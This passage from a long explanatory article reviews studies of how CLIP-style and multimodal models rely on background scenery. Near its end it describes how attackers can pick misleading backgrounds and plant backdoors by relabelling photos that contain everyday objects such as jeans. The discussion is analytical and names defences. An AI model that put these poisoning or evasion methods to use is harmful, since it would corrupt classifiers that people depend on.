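| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's own | 73.1 | 56.6 | 16.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9 | 63.3 | 17.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
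| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's own | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 |
| ViT-H/14 | DFN-5B | 88.6 | 79.1 | 9.4 |

Every model does worse on the hard group. The drop is smaller for larger models and for those trained on the more strictly filtered DataComp and DFN collections. Training on the 2 billion pairs of LAION-2B instead of the 400 million of LAION-400M makes little difference. Networks trained on ImageNet labels also do worse on the hard group, with drops ranging from 7.7 points for the best network to 20.3 for AlexNet.

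The drops partly reflect how Wang and colleagues chose the groups. They looked for backgrounds on which one model did badly, so they were bound to find a drop for that model. Some of that drop can be due to chance. If a model's true accuracy is 70% on both of two backgrounds, its measured accuracies on 150 photographs of each will still differ by more than 5 points about a third of the time. Gaps that large are more likely to turn up when there are more backgrounds to choose from. But chance can't produce anything like an average drop of 30 points. Wang and colleagues disclosed this deliberate selection bias, and they left out both the ViT-B/32 network and LAION-400M when they studied the effects of model size and training data.

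A more serious problem is that photographs on the hard background may be harder to classify for reasons other than the background. A vulture in the sky usually has its wings spread, while one in a tree usually has them folded. If a second model also does worse on the hard photographs, the difficulty isn't peculiar to the first model, but it could still come from either the tree or the folded wings. One way to find out is to remove the background from both groups of photographs.

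### Removing the background from both groups

In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) removed the background using a program that outlines the objects in an image. They painted everything outside the chosen outline grey, cropped the picture to a square around the animal, and enlarged it. If the background caused the whole gap between the easy and hard groups, the gap should disappear. For a CLIP model with the ViT-L/14 network, it fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points. The researchers conclude that the hard photographs may be harder to classify for reasons other than the background.

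They also tried AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the outline as an extra input and focuses on what is inside it. Its gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence that the background causes little of the gap, because AlphaCLIP still receives the whole photograph. On Waterbirds, where the background is misleading by design, the grey method raised worst-group accuracy to 96.0%, while AlphaCLIP reached 89.1% with the same outlines. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that backgrounds still affect AlphaCLIP a little.

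In the grey method, the program outlines several objects, and Rubinstein and colleagues picked the one for which the classifier gave the highest probability to the correct label. Nobody could do this in practice, but it hardly affected the result, since choosing the outline without the label reduced the gap to 8.8 points rather than 8.5. The method also enlarges the animals, which matters more. If the animals in the hard photographs tended to be smaller, enlarging them would have closed part of the gap even with the background left in, and the background would account for less than the 6.5 points by which the gap shrank. On the other hand, a branch in front of a vulture stays there when the rest of the tree turns grey, so the remaining 8.5 points still include some effects of the surroundings.

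On this evidence, removable scenery caused at most about 43% of the gap (6.5 of 15.0 points). This share varies between models. For two models trained on the filtered DataComp and DFN collections, removing the background barely changed the gap, which stayed at about 10 points for one and 6 for the other.

### Finding the part of the image behind an error

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, asked a different question about CounterAnimal. For each wrong answer, they tried to find out whether it came from the object or the background. Their method, cluster-based concept importance, has four steps:

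1. CLIP's image network divides the photograph into small square patches and computes an embedding for each. The method sorts patches with similar embeddings into clusters (seven in the published examples), so that one cluster might cover the water and another the bird.
2. It blocks one cluster at a time, so that no other part of the network can draw on those patches.
3. It records how much this lowers the similarity between the image and the name of the class that CLIP chose.
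4. It colours each cluster by the size of this drop. The result is a saliency map, a picture of which image regions an explanation method holds responsible for a prediction.

A second program then outlines the foreground. An error counts as foreground-driven if the coloured regions overlap mostly with the foreground, and as background-driven otherwise. For each foreground-driven error, the researchers also asked GPT-4o, a language model, whether the correct class and the predicted class look alike.

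The CLIP model in this test, a ViT-B/16, misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Agarwal and colleagues report background-driven errors at 6.2% for the easy photographs and 7.3% for the hard ones. They do not state plainly whether these are percentages of all photographs or only of the errors, but the figures must be percentages of the errors. Confusion between similar classes, reported in the same way, is 60.4% for CounterAnimal as a whole, and the model misclassified fewer than half of the photographs.

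Background-driven errors occur in 2.0% of the easy photographs (6.2% of the 32.1% misclassified) and 3.4% of the hard ones (7.3% of the 46.6% misclassified). Agarwal and colleagues correctly stress that these errors make up almost the same share of all errors in both groups, but their rate is still about 70% higher in the hard group. The 1.4-point difference is about a tenth of the 14.5-point gap between the groups' error rates, whereas grey backgrounds removed 43% of a similar gap for a larger model.

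Part of the reason is that the method counts an error as background-driven only if the background supplied most of the evidence for the wrong class, but a background can cause an error by supplying much less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a jaguar's body adds 10 points to the score for "jaguar" and 9 to the score for "cheetah", because the two look alike. Dry grass behind it adds 2 points to "cheetah" and none to "jaguar", so "cheetah" wins by 11 to 10. Nine of those 11 points come from the animal, so the method counts the error as foreground-driven, and GPT-4o would presumably answer that the two classes look alike. But the classifier would have answered "jaguar" against a plain wall, so the background also caused the error.

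GPT-4o received only the two class names, not the photograph, so its answer shows that the two classes are easy to confuse, but not why CLIP confused them in this picture.

The method may miss background cues for two other reasons. The outlining program was set to include all foreground objects, so a bucket next to the animal counts as foreground. If CLIP bases a wrong answer on the bucket, the method classes the error as foreground-driven, although the bucket is a background cue, like the angler's hand in the tench photographs. Blocking one cluster at a time can also miss evidence that occurs twice. If the water and the reeds are each enough to suggest "water snake", blocking only one of them will change little.

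The saliency maps did well in a standard check. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked pixels with noise, step by step, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell faster than it did with maps from any other method they tried. So the maps find regions that affect CLIP's accuracy. The weak point is the step that converts a map into a label of "object" or "background".

### New backgrounds for the same objects

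Agarwal and colleagues also built a test set, COVAR, in which they changed the backgrounds themselves. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes, such as zebras and dishwashers. They used Emu2, a model that edits images according to written instructions, to place each object in 20 settings, including a desert, a living room, a crowded market and a railway track. A ViT-B/16 CLIP model's accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower on the resulting 33,000 images than on the originals. It fell by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels (small birds that live along streams), but hardly at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes.

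According to the cluster method, the background drove only 15.6% of the errors on these edited images, compared with 9.1% on ImageNet and 6.7% on CounterAnimal. The model's accuracy was about 76% on the originals and 52.2% on the edited images. If the 9.1% also holds for these 33 classes, background-driven errors rose from about 2.2% of the original images to 7.5% of the edited ones. That increase explains about 5 points of the 23.8-point drop in accuracy.

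Some of the remaining 18 or so points may be errors like the jaguar's, in which the new scenery pushed the classifier from one class to a similar one. The rest may come from the editing. The researchers told Emu2 to change only the background, but it may still have altered details of the object, such as a lizard's scales. Comparing edited with unedited images can't separate damage to the object from the effect of the new scenery.

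The damage done by editing can be large. In ImageNet-9, cutting and pasting caused about 70% of the accuracy loss for the ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet, and the misleading scenery caused about 30%. If the proportions were the same in COVAR, the scenery would account for about 7 of the 23.8 points. But Emu2 doesn't leave the ragged edges of a cut-out, so the proportions in COVAR could be quite different. The chimpanzees and warplanes show that an object can remain recognisable after editing, but a slug or a lizard may depend more on fine detail that is easily lost. Placing each object in a newly generated version of its usual setting would measure the editing damage separately.

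COVAR also contains versions of the edited images with a smaller object, a new viewpoint and other changes. For the ViT-B/16 model trained by OpenAI, a new viewpoint and a smaller object lowered accuracy by almost the same amount, from 52.2% to 26.1% and 25.0%. But the share of background-driven errors rose only to 16.8% with the new viewpoint, while it rose to 33.9% with the smaller object. As a percentage of all images, background-driven errors more than tripled when the object shrank, from 7.5% to 25.4%. This agrees with the earlier finding that scenery matters most when the object is small. It also suggests that the cluster method measures something real, since it doesn't simply blame the background whenever accuracy falls. (Some of the rise could still be an artefact, because a cluster made of whole patches is more likely to spill over the edges of a very small object.)

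### Why the results are closer than they look

The figures from the two re-analyses of CounterAnimal can't be compared directly, because one is a share of the gap between the groups and the other is a share of all errors. The grey-background result can be converted into a rough share of all errors. The matching CLIP model in Wang and colleagues' table misclassifies 14.6% of the 7,174 easy photographs and 29.7% of the 5,926 hard ones, or about 2,800 in total. If the background is responsible for 6.5 points of the error on the hard photographs, it caused about 385 errors, or 14% of the total. The cluster method gives 6.7% for a smaller model.

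The 14% figure excludes any errors that the background caused in the easy group and includes whatever the enlargement contributed. It also relies on class averages holding for the whole collection. The cluster method's estimate is probably too low, for the reasons above. Even if the background caused the entire 15-point gap, it would account for about 32% of this model's errors on CounterAnimal, which contains only classes and backgrounds that Wang and colleagues chose because accuracy differed between them. Most of the errors on these photographs must therefore have other causes.

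Accuracy can still fall sharply when the background changes, because background cues usually help in ordinary photographs. Agarwal and colleagues show a CounterAnimal photograph of a water ouzel that CLIP labelled correctly from the water around it, so the photograph doesn't count as any kind of error. But when Emu2 moved water ouzels to deserts and living rooms, accuracy on them fell by more than 50 points.

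## Do larger and newer models still rely on the background?

Models newer than those in the ImageNet-9 tests are larger and learn from far more photographs, which should make them rely less on the background. Billions of web images include many deer on beaches, roads and lawns, which a smaller collection may lack. A larger network trained on more pictures of deer should also recognise them more reliably, and a reliable enough object cue outweighs the scenery. The more accurate networks did tend to have smaller background gaps on ImageNet-9, and the larger CLIP models had smaller drops in accuracy on CounterAnimal.

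However, a larger web collection isn't necessarily more balanced. If 5% of deer photographs show no forest, ten times as many photographs at the same proportion will contain ten times as many exceptions, but also ten times as many deer in forests, so relying on the forest lowers a model's average error just as much. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, add that zero-shot classification has no later training stage that could correct what a model learned from the web.

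### An early CLIP model on Waterbirds

OpenAI trained its original CLIP models on 400 million pairs of images and captions. Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, tested one on Waterbirds without training it on that dataset. Its accuracy in percent was:

| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3 | 70.1 |
| Landbirds | 90.5 | 99.1 |

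The wrong background lowered the model's accuracy by 18.2 points on waterbirds and 8.6 points on landbirds. The model must have learned from the web to associate birds with scenery. It still classified most birds correctly on the wrong background, so it was far from relying on the scenery alone.

Ranasinghe and colleagues also trained their own CLIP model on at most 134 million image-text pairs. It lost 32.1 points on waterbirds and 32.9 on landbirds. This fits the idea that more data helps, though the two CLIP models also used different text networks. A modified version, CLIPpy, lost only 2.0 and 4.1 points. It started from pretrained networks and combined the parts of an image by keeping the strongest value of each feature. So a model's design can matter as much as the amount of data.

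Rubinstein and colleagues compared two of OpenAI's CLIP models on three tests with misleading backgrounds, and the larger model did better on all three. The smaller model used a ResNet-50 network and the larger one a ViT-L/14. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 72.9% for the smaller model and 83.6% for the larger one. On UrbanCars, it was 64.8% and 87.2%. On ImageNet-9 objects with random backgrounds, accuracy was 81.1% and 91.9%. The two networks also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

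### A comparison of 194 models

Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 publicly available models that match images with text, including CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2. The models have between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Their training data came from 24 collections, ranging in size from 13 million to 12.8 billion image-text pairs.

Every model took three zero-shot tests. The first was ordinary ImageNet classification. The second used celebrity photographs, in which gender can mislead a model about hair colour. The third was UrbanCars, in which both the scene and an extra object can mislead it about the type of car. The table shows rank correlations, which are 1 if models that rank higher on one measure always rank higher on the other, and 0 if there is no such tendency:

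| | ImageNet accuracy | Worst group, celebrity photographs | Worst group, UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet accuracy | – | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Larger models usually do better on ImageNet. This tendency is weaker when models classify hair colour and gender can mislead them, and it disappears in the worst-performing group of UrbanCars, where two attributes can mislead. The effect of training set size weakens less. However, the two tests differ in what models classify as well as in the number of misleading attributes, and gender is not a background cue.

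A cleaner comparison uses only UrbanCars and sorts its images by what is misleading:

| Misleading cue | Correlation of accuracy with model size | Correlation of accuracy with training-set size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Background | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Extra object | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.54 |

When only the background misleads, larger models do better almost as consistently as when nothing does. The benefit of size is much weaker when the extra object misleads. Sarridis and colleagues conclude that larger models get better at exploiting context, which helps until several cues point the wrong way. For backgrounds alone, their own figures are more encouraging than the paper's title. (The correlations describe accuracy, not how many points a model loses when the scene changes, so they don't show whether larger models rely less on the scene.)

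### Does size itself help?

Larger models are often trained on better data too, so Sarridis and colleagues also looked at 11 sets of models that differed only in the size of the image network. They compared every pair of sizes within each set, for a total of 26 pairs. On ImageNet, the larger model was on average 2.6 points better, and it was better in 25 of the 26 pairs. On UrbanCars, the larger model's worst-group accuracy was on average 4.2 points lower, but it was higher in 12 pairs and lower in 13.

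That average combines model families that behave differently. In all five sets of SigLIP and SigLIP 2 models, the largest model did worse on UrbanCars than the smallest. In the six sets of CLIP models and the related CLIPA models, the largest did better in four, the same in one and worse in one. On average, the larger model was about 15 points worse in the SigLIP families and about 1 point better in the others. Several of the SigLIP sets contain the same networks at different image resolutions, so they aren't really independent evidence. The results don't support a general rule that size makes models less robust.

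Worst-group accuracy also varies suspiciously widely within a set of models. In one set of SigLIP 2 models, it fell from 82.4% to 34.4% and then rose to 50.4% as the network grew. Differences in how much the models rely on the background could cause this, but so could differences in their general preference for one answer. If a model is biased towards "country car" for every picture, it will misclassify many city cars in any scene, and its worst-group accuracy will be low even if it ignores the scenery.

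The wording of the class names can shift this preference. When Sarridis and colleagues described the two classes by types of car, such as "sedan" and "pickup", the best of the 194 models reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.4%, and models trained on OpenAI's 400 million pairs averaged 48.7%. Yet Rubinstein and colleagues measured 87.2% for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which suggests that the test procedure strongly affects the result. When Sarridis and colleagues repeated their test with 80 other sentence templates, the correlation between size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19, still much lower than on ImageNet.

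Smaller image patches helped more reliably. Networks that divided the image into patches 16 pixels wide had a worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars 6.8 points higher, on average, than matching networks with patches 32 pixels wide, and they did better in six of seven comparisons. Smaller patches preserve more detail, which presumably helps most when the object is small.

### Better data or just more of it?

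Sarridis and colleagues also attribute gains of up to 25 points to careful selection of training data. On UrbanCars, models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered collection, averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy, while those trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, an unfiltered collection of similar size, averaged 54.1%.

The paper attributes this gap to curation alone, but its other figures don't fit that explanation well. Models trained on the unfiltered CommonPool-1B and models trained on DataComp-1B, a filtered collection of the same size, both averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, even though those trained on the filtered data scored 23 points higher on ImageNet. Models trained on MetaCLIP2-2.5B, another curated collection, averaged 49.7%, less than those trained on unfiltered CommonCrawl data. These averages also cover different networks, and the makers of DFNDR-2B did more than filter the data. Filtering may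 still help against some backgrounds, since the models trained on filtered data had smaller drops on CounterAnimal. But a filter that selects images with closely matching captions doesn't necessarily select animals against unusual backgrounds, such as deer on beaches.

### Can a model tell a hummingbird from a feeder?

A study of CLIP's internals found more favourable results for larger models. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) split the embeddings of four CLIP networks, from ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14, into thousands of components, each responding to some pattern in the image. They then looked for components that contributed unusually strongly when CLIP confidently misclassified an image.

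This uncovered more than 220 failures, which came from words with two meanings (such as "crane"), compound names (such as "Egyptian cat"), writing in the image, and spurious visual cues. Dreyer and colleagues added 50 of the spurious ImageNet features that Neuhaus and colleagues found, and used the misleading images as distractors.

The main measure, "spurious AUC", is the probability that a random image of the class matches the class name better than a random distractor does. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A second measure, "valid AUC", replaces the distractors with images from unrelated ImageNet classes. Larger CLIP networks consistently scored higher on both.

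This is consistent with the UrbanCars result because the two tests measure different things. Worst-group accuracy concerns a visible object in misleading surroundings, and it depends on which class gets the highest score. Spurious AUC mostly concerns images in which the object is absent, and it compares the scores that different images get for one class. Suppose every hummingbird image scores 0.30 for "hummingbird" and every empty feeder image scores 0.25. The spurious AUC is 1, but if no other class scores above 0.22 for the feeder images, the model still labels them "hummingbird". Conversely, a model with a strong preference for "country car" can have poor worst-group accuracy even if every country car scores higher for that class than every urban car.

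Dreyer and colleagues also found that CLIP was less affected by spurious visual cues when it classified images using written class names than when it used a new last layer trained on its embeddings. In a medical example, they trained such a layer to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, from the embeddings of a CLIP model adapted to skin images. The layer learned to treat a red tint in the background as evidence against melanoma. Making the images redder lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised accuracy on the other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. A classifier built on a broadly trained model can therefore still depend on the background if the labelled images for the final task contain a misleading link between background and class.

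### Multimodal language models

A multimodal language model takes images as well as text and answers in text. It usually contains an image network, often one from CLIP, so it could inherit that network's reliance on background cues. But it also has a much larger language model that interprets the image network's output.

*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested this with images made by the generator Stable Diffusion, showing 113 kinds of object in 468 settings each, for example a backpack in a wheat field. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 CLIP model labelled 95.8% of these images correctly, so a strange setting alone rarely caused an error. The researchers then kept only images that three CLIP models and a ResNet-50 all mislabelled, and had people check them. At most about one in 24 of the generated images could pass this selection.

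The four multimodal models chose between the correct label and the wrong label that CLIP had found most likely. Their accuracy in percent was:

| Model | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-D, unusual backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8 | 71.8 |
| LLaVA | 79.3 | 52.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 89.1 | 73.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 85.8 | 68.8 |

Guessing would give 50%, so LLaVA did hardly better than chance on the unusual backgrounds. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 20.6% that a CLIP ViT-B/16 model scored, because that model had to choose from a full list of classes. Using CLIP networks to pick the images also puts multimodal models that contain one of those networks at a disadvantage.

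Rubinstein and colleagues' experiment suggests that the background caused many of the failures. When they painted it grey and enlarged the object, the accuracy of a ViT-L/14 CLIP model on these images rose from 17.6% to 60.4%, or to 68.0% when they used the correct label to choose the object's outline. Zhang and colleagues had picked the images partly because this model got them wrong, so one would expect its accuracy to start near 0%, not at 17.6%. Some of the failures may therefore depend on small differences in procedure.

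*MM-SpuBench* (2024) also used images that a CLIP model had misclassified, but most of them were real photographs. GPT-4V, a multimodal model from OpenAI, sorted the images by the probable source of confusion and wrote questions with four possible answers. For an image of a boot in a bathroom, models had to identify what was standing "next to the hygiene products", and one wrong answer was a container for liquids. On the questions about backgrounds, GPT-4V scored 83.6%, GPT-4o 80.6%, Claude 3 Opus 80.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 60.1%. LLaVA-1.5 scored 34.2% with a 7-billion-parameter language model and 52.7% with a 13-billion-parameter one, compared with 25% for guessing.

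Most of the models did better on questions about backgrounds than on those about relative size or unusual viewing angles. But the test has no matching questions with the same objects in their usual settings, so it doesn't show how many wrong answers the background caused. The questions also test whether a model can follow an indirect description, and GPT-4V may have had an advantage on questions it wrote. Telling the models which kind of misleading cue to expect, and asking them to reason about it, had mixed results. On background questions, it raised Claude 3 Opus's accuracy to 85.5% but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's to 50.3%.

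A newer test, *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025), covers both objects that models miss and objects they report that aren't there. It uses ordinary photographs from COCO, with a language model choosing objects that were present but unexpected in the scene, and CLIP choosing objects that were absent but would have suited it. The 18 multimodal models tested did significantly worse in these cases. The failures resemble the cow that Clarifai missed on the beach and the sheep that Microsoft's service reported on empty hills, so multimodal models still made both kinds of error in 2025. An unexpected object in a real photograph may also be small or partly hidden, so the scene may not be the only reason a model misses it.

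### A violin on a baseball field

The clearest test of size in multimodal models uses actions instead of objects. Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025), in *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, used videos in which a person from one clip appears on the background of another, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. The models had to choose among the person's action, the action that suits the background, and three unrelated actions. The table shows how often they chose each, in percent:

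| Model | Person's action | Background's action | Unrelated action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only, a video classifier | 35.8 | 55.4 | 8.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 29.3 | 53.7 | 17.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 25.5 | 58.9 | 15.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 40.3 | 48.8 | 10.9 |
| InternVL3-78B | 45.7 | 48.4 | 5.9 |

All five models chose the background's action more often than the person's. The last two are multimodal language models from the same family, and the second is nearly ten times as large as the first. The larger model recognised the person's action 5.4 points more often, almost entirely because it chose fewer unrelated actions. The background misled the two models about equally often.

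With more frames from each video, InternVL3 recognised more of the people's actions and chose the background's action less often, presumably because some movements are hard to recognise from a single picture. CLIP and SigLIP 2 saw only the middle frame, so part of InternVL3's advantage over them may come from the extra frames. The role of movement also limits what the experiment can show about objects, since a classifier can recognise a deer without seeing it move.

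The effect depended heavily on how distinctive the background was. In a harder version of the test with 400 possible answers, CLIP labelled 89.1% of the videos with a weather-forecast background as "presenting weather forecast", whatever the person was doing. The background never led it to answer "playing clarinet", presumably because people play the clarinet in many kinds of places.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. Zhou and colleagues told another multimodal model, GPT-4o mini, to consider only the person, which reduced its background errors by 4.75 points. They then had GPT-4.1 write and revise the instructions over 20 rounds, and the best version reduced background errors by 9.85 points. So the model could rely more on the person than it did by default, but it still made many background errors.

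The multimodal models in all these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how far the frontier models of late 2026 rely on the background. High scores on general image benchmarks wouldn't show this either. Three of the models that Sarridis and colleagues tested had ImageNet accuracies between 83.0% and 85.0%, but worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars.

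## How does this differ from an adversarial example, and can an attacker use it?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make a model give a wrong answer. The best-known kind is a photograph with changes to its pixels that people don't notice but that make a classifier call a deer a truck. A deer on a beach can cause a similar error, but the two cases differ in several ways:

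| | Tiny adversarial change | Misleading scenery |
|---|---|---|
| Can people see it? | Usually not | Yes |
| Does it need an attacker? | Yes, someone has to work out the change | No, although someone could choose the scenery on purpose |
| How large is the change? | Very small | Every pixel outside the object may be different |
| Does the feature predict the label in ordinary photographs? | Disputed | Yes, in the training data |

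The dispute in the last row matters here because it decides whether the two problems have a common cause.

### Do tiny changes contain real evidence?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that tiny changes to an image can fool classifiers because classifiers learn patterns that people can't see but that do predict the label. Training rewards anything that lowers average error, so a faint pattern in the pixels is as useful as a tail or a pair of ears if it predicts the label equally well.

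Their definitions use the average of y × f(x), where y is +1 for a deer and −1 for a horse, and f(x) is the value of a feature in photograph x. The feature is useful if this average is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst permitted small change to every photograph. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average is 0.9 for a forest feature and 0.3 for a faint pixel pattern. If small changes can lower the forest feature's average by 0.1, it is still 0.8, so the feature is robust. If they can lower the pixel pattern's average by 0.5, to −0.2, the pattern is useful but non-robust, because after the attack it tends to indicate the wrong animal.

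To test whether such patterns exist, Ilyas and colleagues slightly changed each training photograph in CIFAR-10 so that an existing network assigned it to a different class, then labelled the photograph with that wrong class. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, with a frog labelled "truck", for example. A new network trained on these pictures classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained normally and 10% for guessing.

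Some of that accuracy could have come from visible features, since the changes may have made those features match the new labels slightly. A stricter version of the experiment gave all images in a class the same wrong label, so all frogs might be labelled "truck". A network that learned what a frog looks like would call every frog in the test a truck. The new network was still right on 43.7% of the test photographs, so it must have learned a lot from the tiny changes.

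*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that not all adversarial examples are like this. Nakkiran made tiny changes that fooled one network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network of the same design only 0.8% of the time. With the standard method, 52.1% of the changes also worked on the new network. When he repeated the stricter experiment with his own changes, the resulting network gave the correct label for only 2.5% of ordinary test photographs and the shifted wrong label for 75.9%. It had learned the visible objects under their wrong names, so it had learned almost nothing from the tiny changes.

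In another of Nakkiran's examples, a network had to tell black images from white ones, but 10% of the training labels were wrong. A good classifier for this task can withstand very large changes to the image. The network was robust early in training, but once it had fitted the wrong labels, a tiny change could flip its answer on almost every test image. The weakness came from memorising errors, not from any pattern that predicts the label.

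Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argued that as long as some do, fixing the flaws of individual networks won't solve the problem. The two results are compatible, and Nakkiran concludes that both kinds of adversarial example exist. A later paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), questions how useful the hidden patterns are. It proposes counting a feature as truly useful only if it remains useful across different ways of training a model.

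The effect of scenery fits Ilyas and colleagues' account much better than Nakkiran's. The link between deer and forest is in the photographs, so any network trained on them can learn it, and switching networks won't reliably remove it. But in Ilyas and colleagues' terms, a forest is a robust feature, because a change too small to see can't add a forest to an image or remove one.

The two problems can still overlap, because a tiny change may contain a faint trace of scenery. In Nakkiran's example, a photograph of a dog is changed so that a network classifies it as an airplane. The standard method may make the picture slightly bluer, because airplanes usually appear against a blue sky. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) repeated the mislabelling experiment on Waterbirds and found that networks trained on ordinary adversarial changes relied heavily on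 the background. This suggests that some of the evidence in those changes was about land and water instead of birds.

### Choosing the worst background

An attacker can also leave the object unchanged and choose a background that misleads the classifier. Xiao and colleagues tested this by pasting objects from ImageNet-9 onto different backgrounds. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class.

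This worst case is compatible with fairly good average accuracy. The nine-class ResNet-50 still classified 75.6% of objects correctly on random backgrounds. Suppose each background has only a 0.1% chance of misleading a network about a given object, and an attacker can choose from 3,600 backgrounds, the number of test images in ImageNet-9's eight other classes. If the chances were independent, at least one background would work 97% of the time. They clearly aren't independent, since one object in eight was classified correctly on every background while others were easy to misclassify.

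Some backgrounds misled the classifier about many different objects. Xiao and colleagues pasted objects from the other eight classes onto backgrounds from insect photographs. The most effective background made a ResNet-50 classify 52% of these objects as insects. For 66.55% of the objects, at least one insect background caused this error. Most of the other backgrounds caused it far less often than the most effective one.

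Average accuracy on random backgrounds is therefore a poor measure of how well a classifier will resist an attacker who chooses the background. A defender also has to look for the worst backgrounds, and can start with the few that affect many objects. Human reviewers can help more here than with invisible changes, because a person who sees a dog on a flower will not call it an insect. The 87.5% figure applies to cut-out objects in nine broad classes, and it doesn't measure how often an attacker would succeed with real objects in real places.

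### Photographs that nobody altered

Ordinary photographs can also fool a classifier if someone selects them for that purpose. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected 7,500 such photographs in 200 ImageNet classes and called the set ImageNet-A. Calling them adversarial stretches the usual definition, because the researchers chose the photographs but did not change them.

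Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded large numbers of photographs and discarded those that ResNet-50 networks could recognise. They then checked the rest by hand for clear pictures of a single class. The photographs also fooled networks that were not used in the selection. DenseNet-121, for example, classified about 2% of them correctly, although ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% on normal photographs of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that the graduate students who worked on the set could classify about 90% of it correctly.

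The 2% comes from a heavily filtered set of photographs, so it doesn't mean that classifiers usually fail on photographs from the web. The researchers downloaded 81,413 photographs of dragonflies, and only 8,925, or 11%, remained after the ResNet-50 filter. Further selection left 80 in the final set, about one in a thousand of those downloaded. ImageNet-A shows that different networks share many weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often those weaknesses cause errors in practice.

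Background cues are one of these weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that classifiers associated wood with nails, snow with shovels, leafy branches with capuchin monkeys, and feeders with hummingbirds. Other errors had little to do with scenery. For instance, networks confused digital clocks with keyboards or calculators, and seemed to rely too much on colour and texture. In pictures of a swimming alligator, the predicted label changed between "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel" from one frame to the next.

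Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, investigated how much the background contributed to misclassification. They observed that objects in ImageNet-A are often smaller than in ImageNet and appear in more cluttered, less typical surroundings, such as a stingray on the shore instead of in the water. They made saliency maps for 100 random photographs, of which the network classified only 6 correctly. In about 70% of the errors, the highlighted region didn't overlap the object.

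They then used an object detector to find likely objects before classifying them. This raised the accuracy of a ResNeXt-101 network from 7.4% to 22.3%, and that of the stronger EfficientNet-B7 from 38.1% to 45.7%. Li, Li and colleagues conclude that the background is an important reason why the photographs are hard to classify. However, the detector also enlarges small objects, and some of the networks had extra training on object locations, so removing scenery does not explain the whole gain. Even the best combination they tried got 46% of the photographs wrong. Removing the background also leaves many errors in place, since classifiers still did much worse than people when the researchers cropped the objects by hand.

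### Everyday objects as triggers

An attacker who can tamper with the training data can create a misleading cue instead of finding an existing one. In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters the data so that the trained model gives a chosen wrong answer whenever a trigger appears. Most research has used digital triggers, which are patterns of pixels added to an image, but a trigger can also be a physical object in the scene.

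Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, found that ImageNet and Open Images, another large collection, already contain objects that can serve as triggers. These are everyday things, such as jeans, that appear in photographs alongside many other objects. When the researchers changed the labels of such photographs, the models they trained behaved like models trained on purpose-made collections of physical triggers. Although the objects occur naturally in the photographs, someone has to change the labels to create the backdoor.

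The hummingbird feeder, by contrast, becomes a trigger without any false labels. Someone who knows about such a cue could exploit it without ever having access to the training data.

The two cases need different defences. Checking labels and controlling who can edit a dataset should help against a planted trigger, since a person can see that the altered labels are wrong. These measures don't help with the feeder, because the labels are correct. Software that searches for digital triggers is not a reliable substitute for these measures. Wenger and colleagues report that existing defences against digital triggers fail against physical ones, partly because a real object in a photograph looks like any other object.

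### Does training against tiny changes help?

The standard defence against tiny changes is adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly alter the training images to fool the current network and teach it to label them correctly anyway. One might expect this to make the network harder to fool in general, including by scenery.

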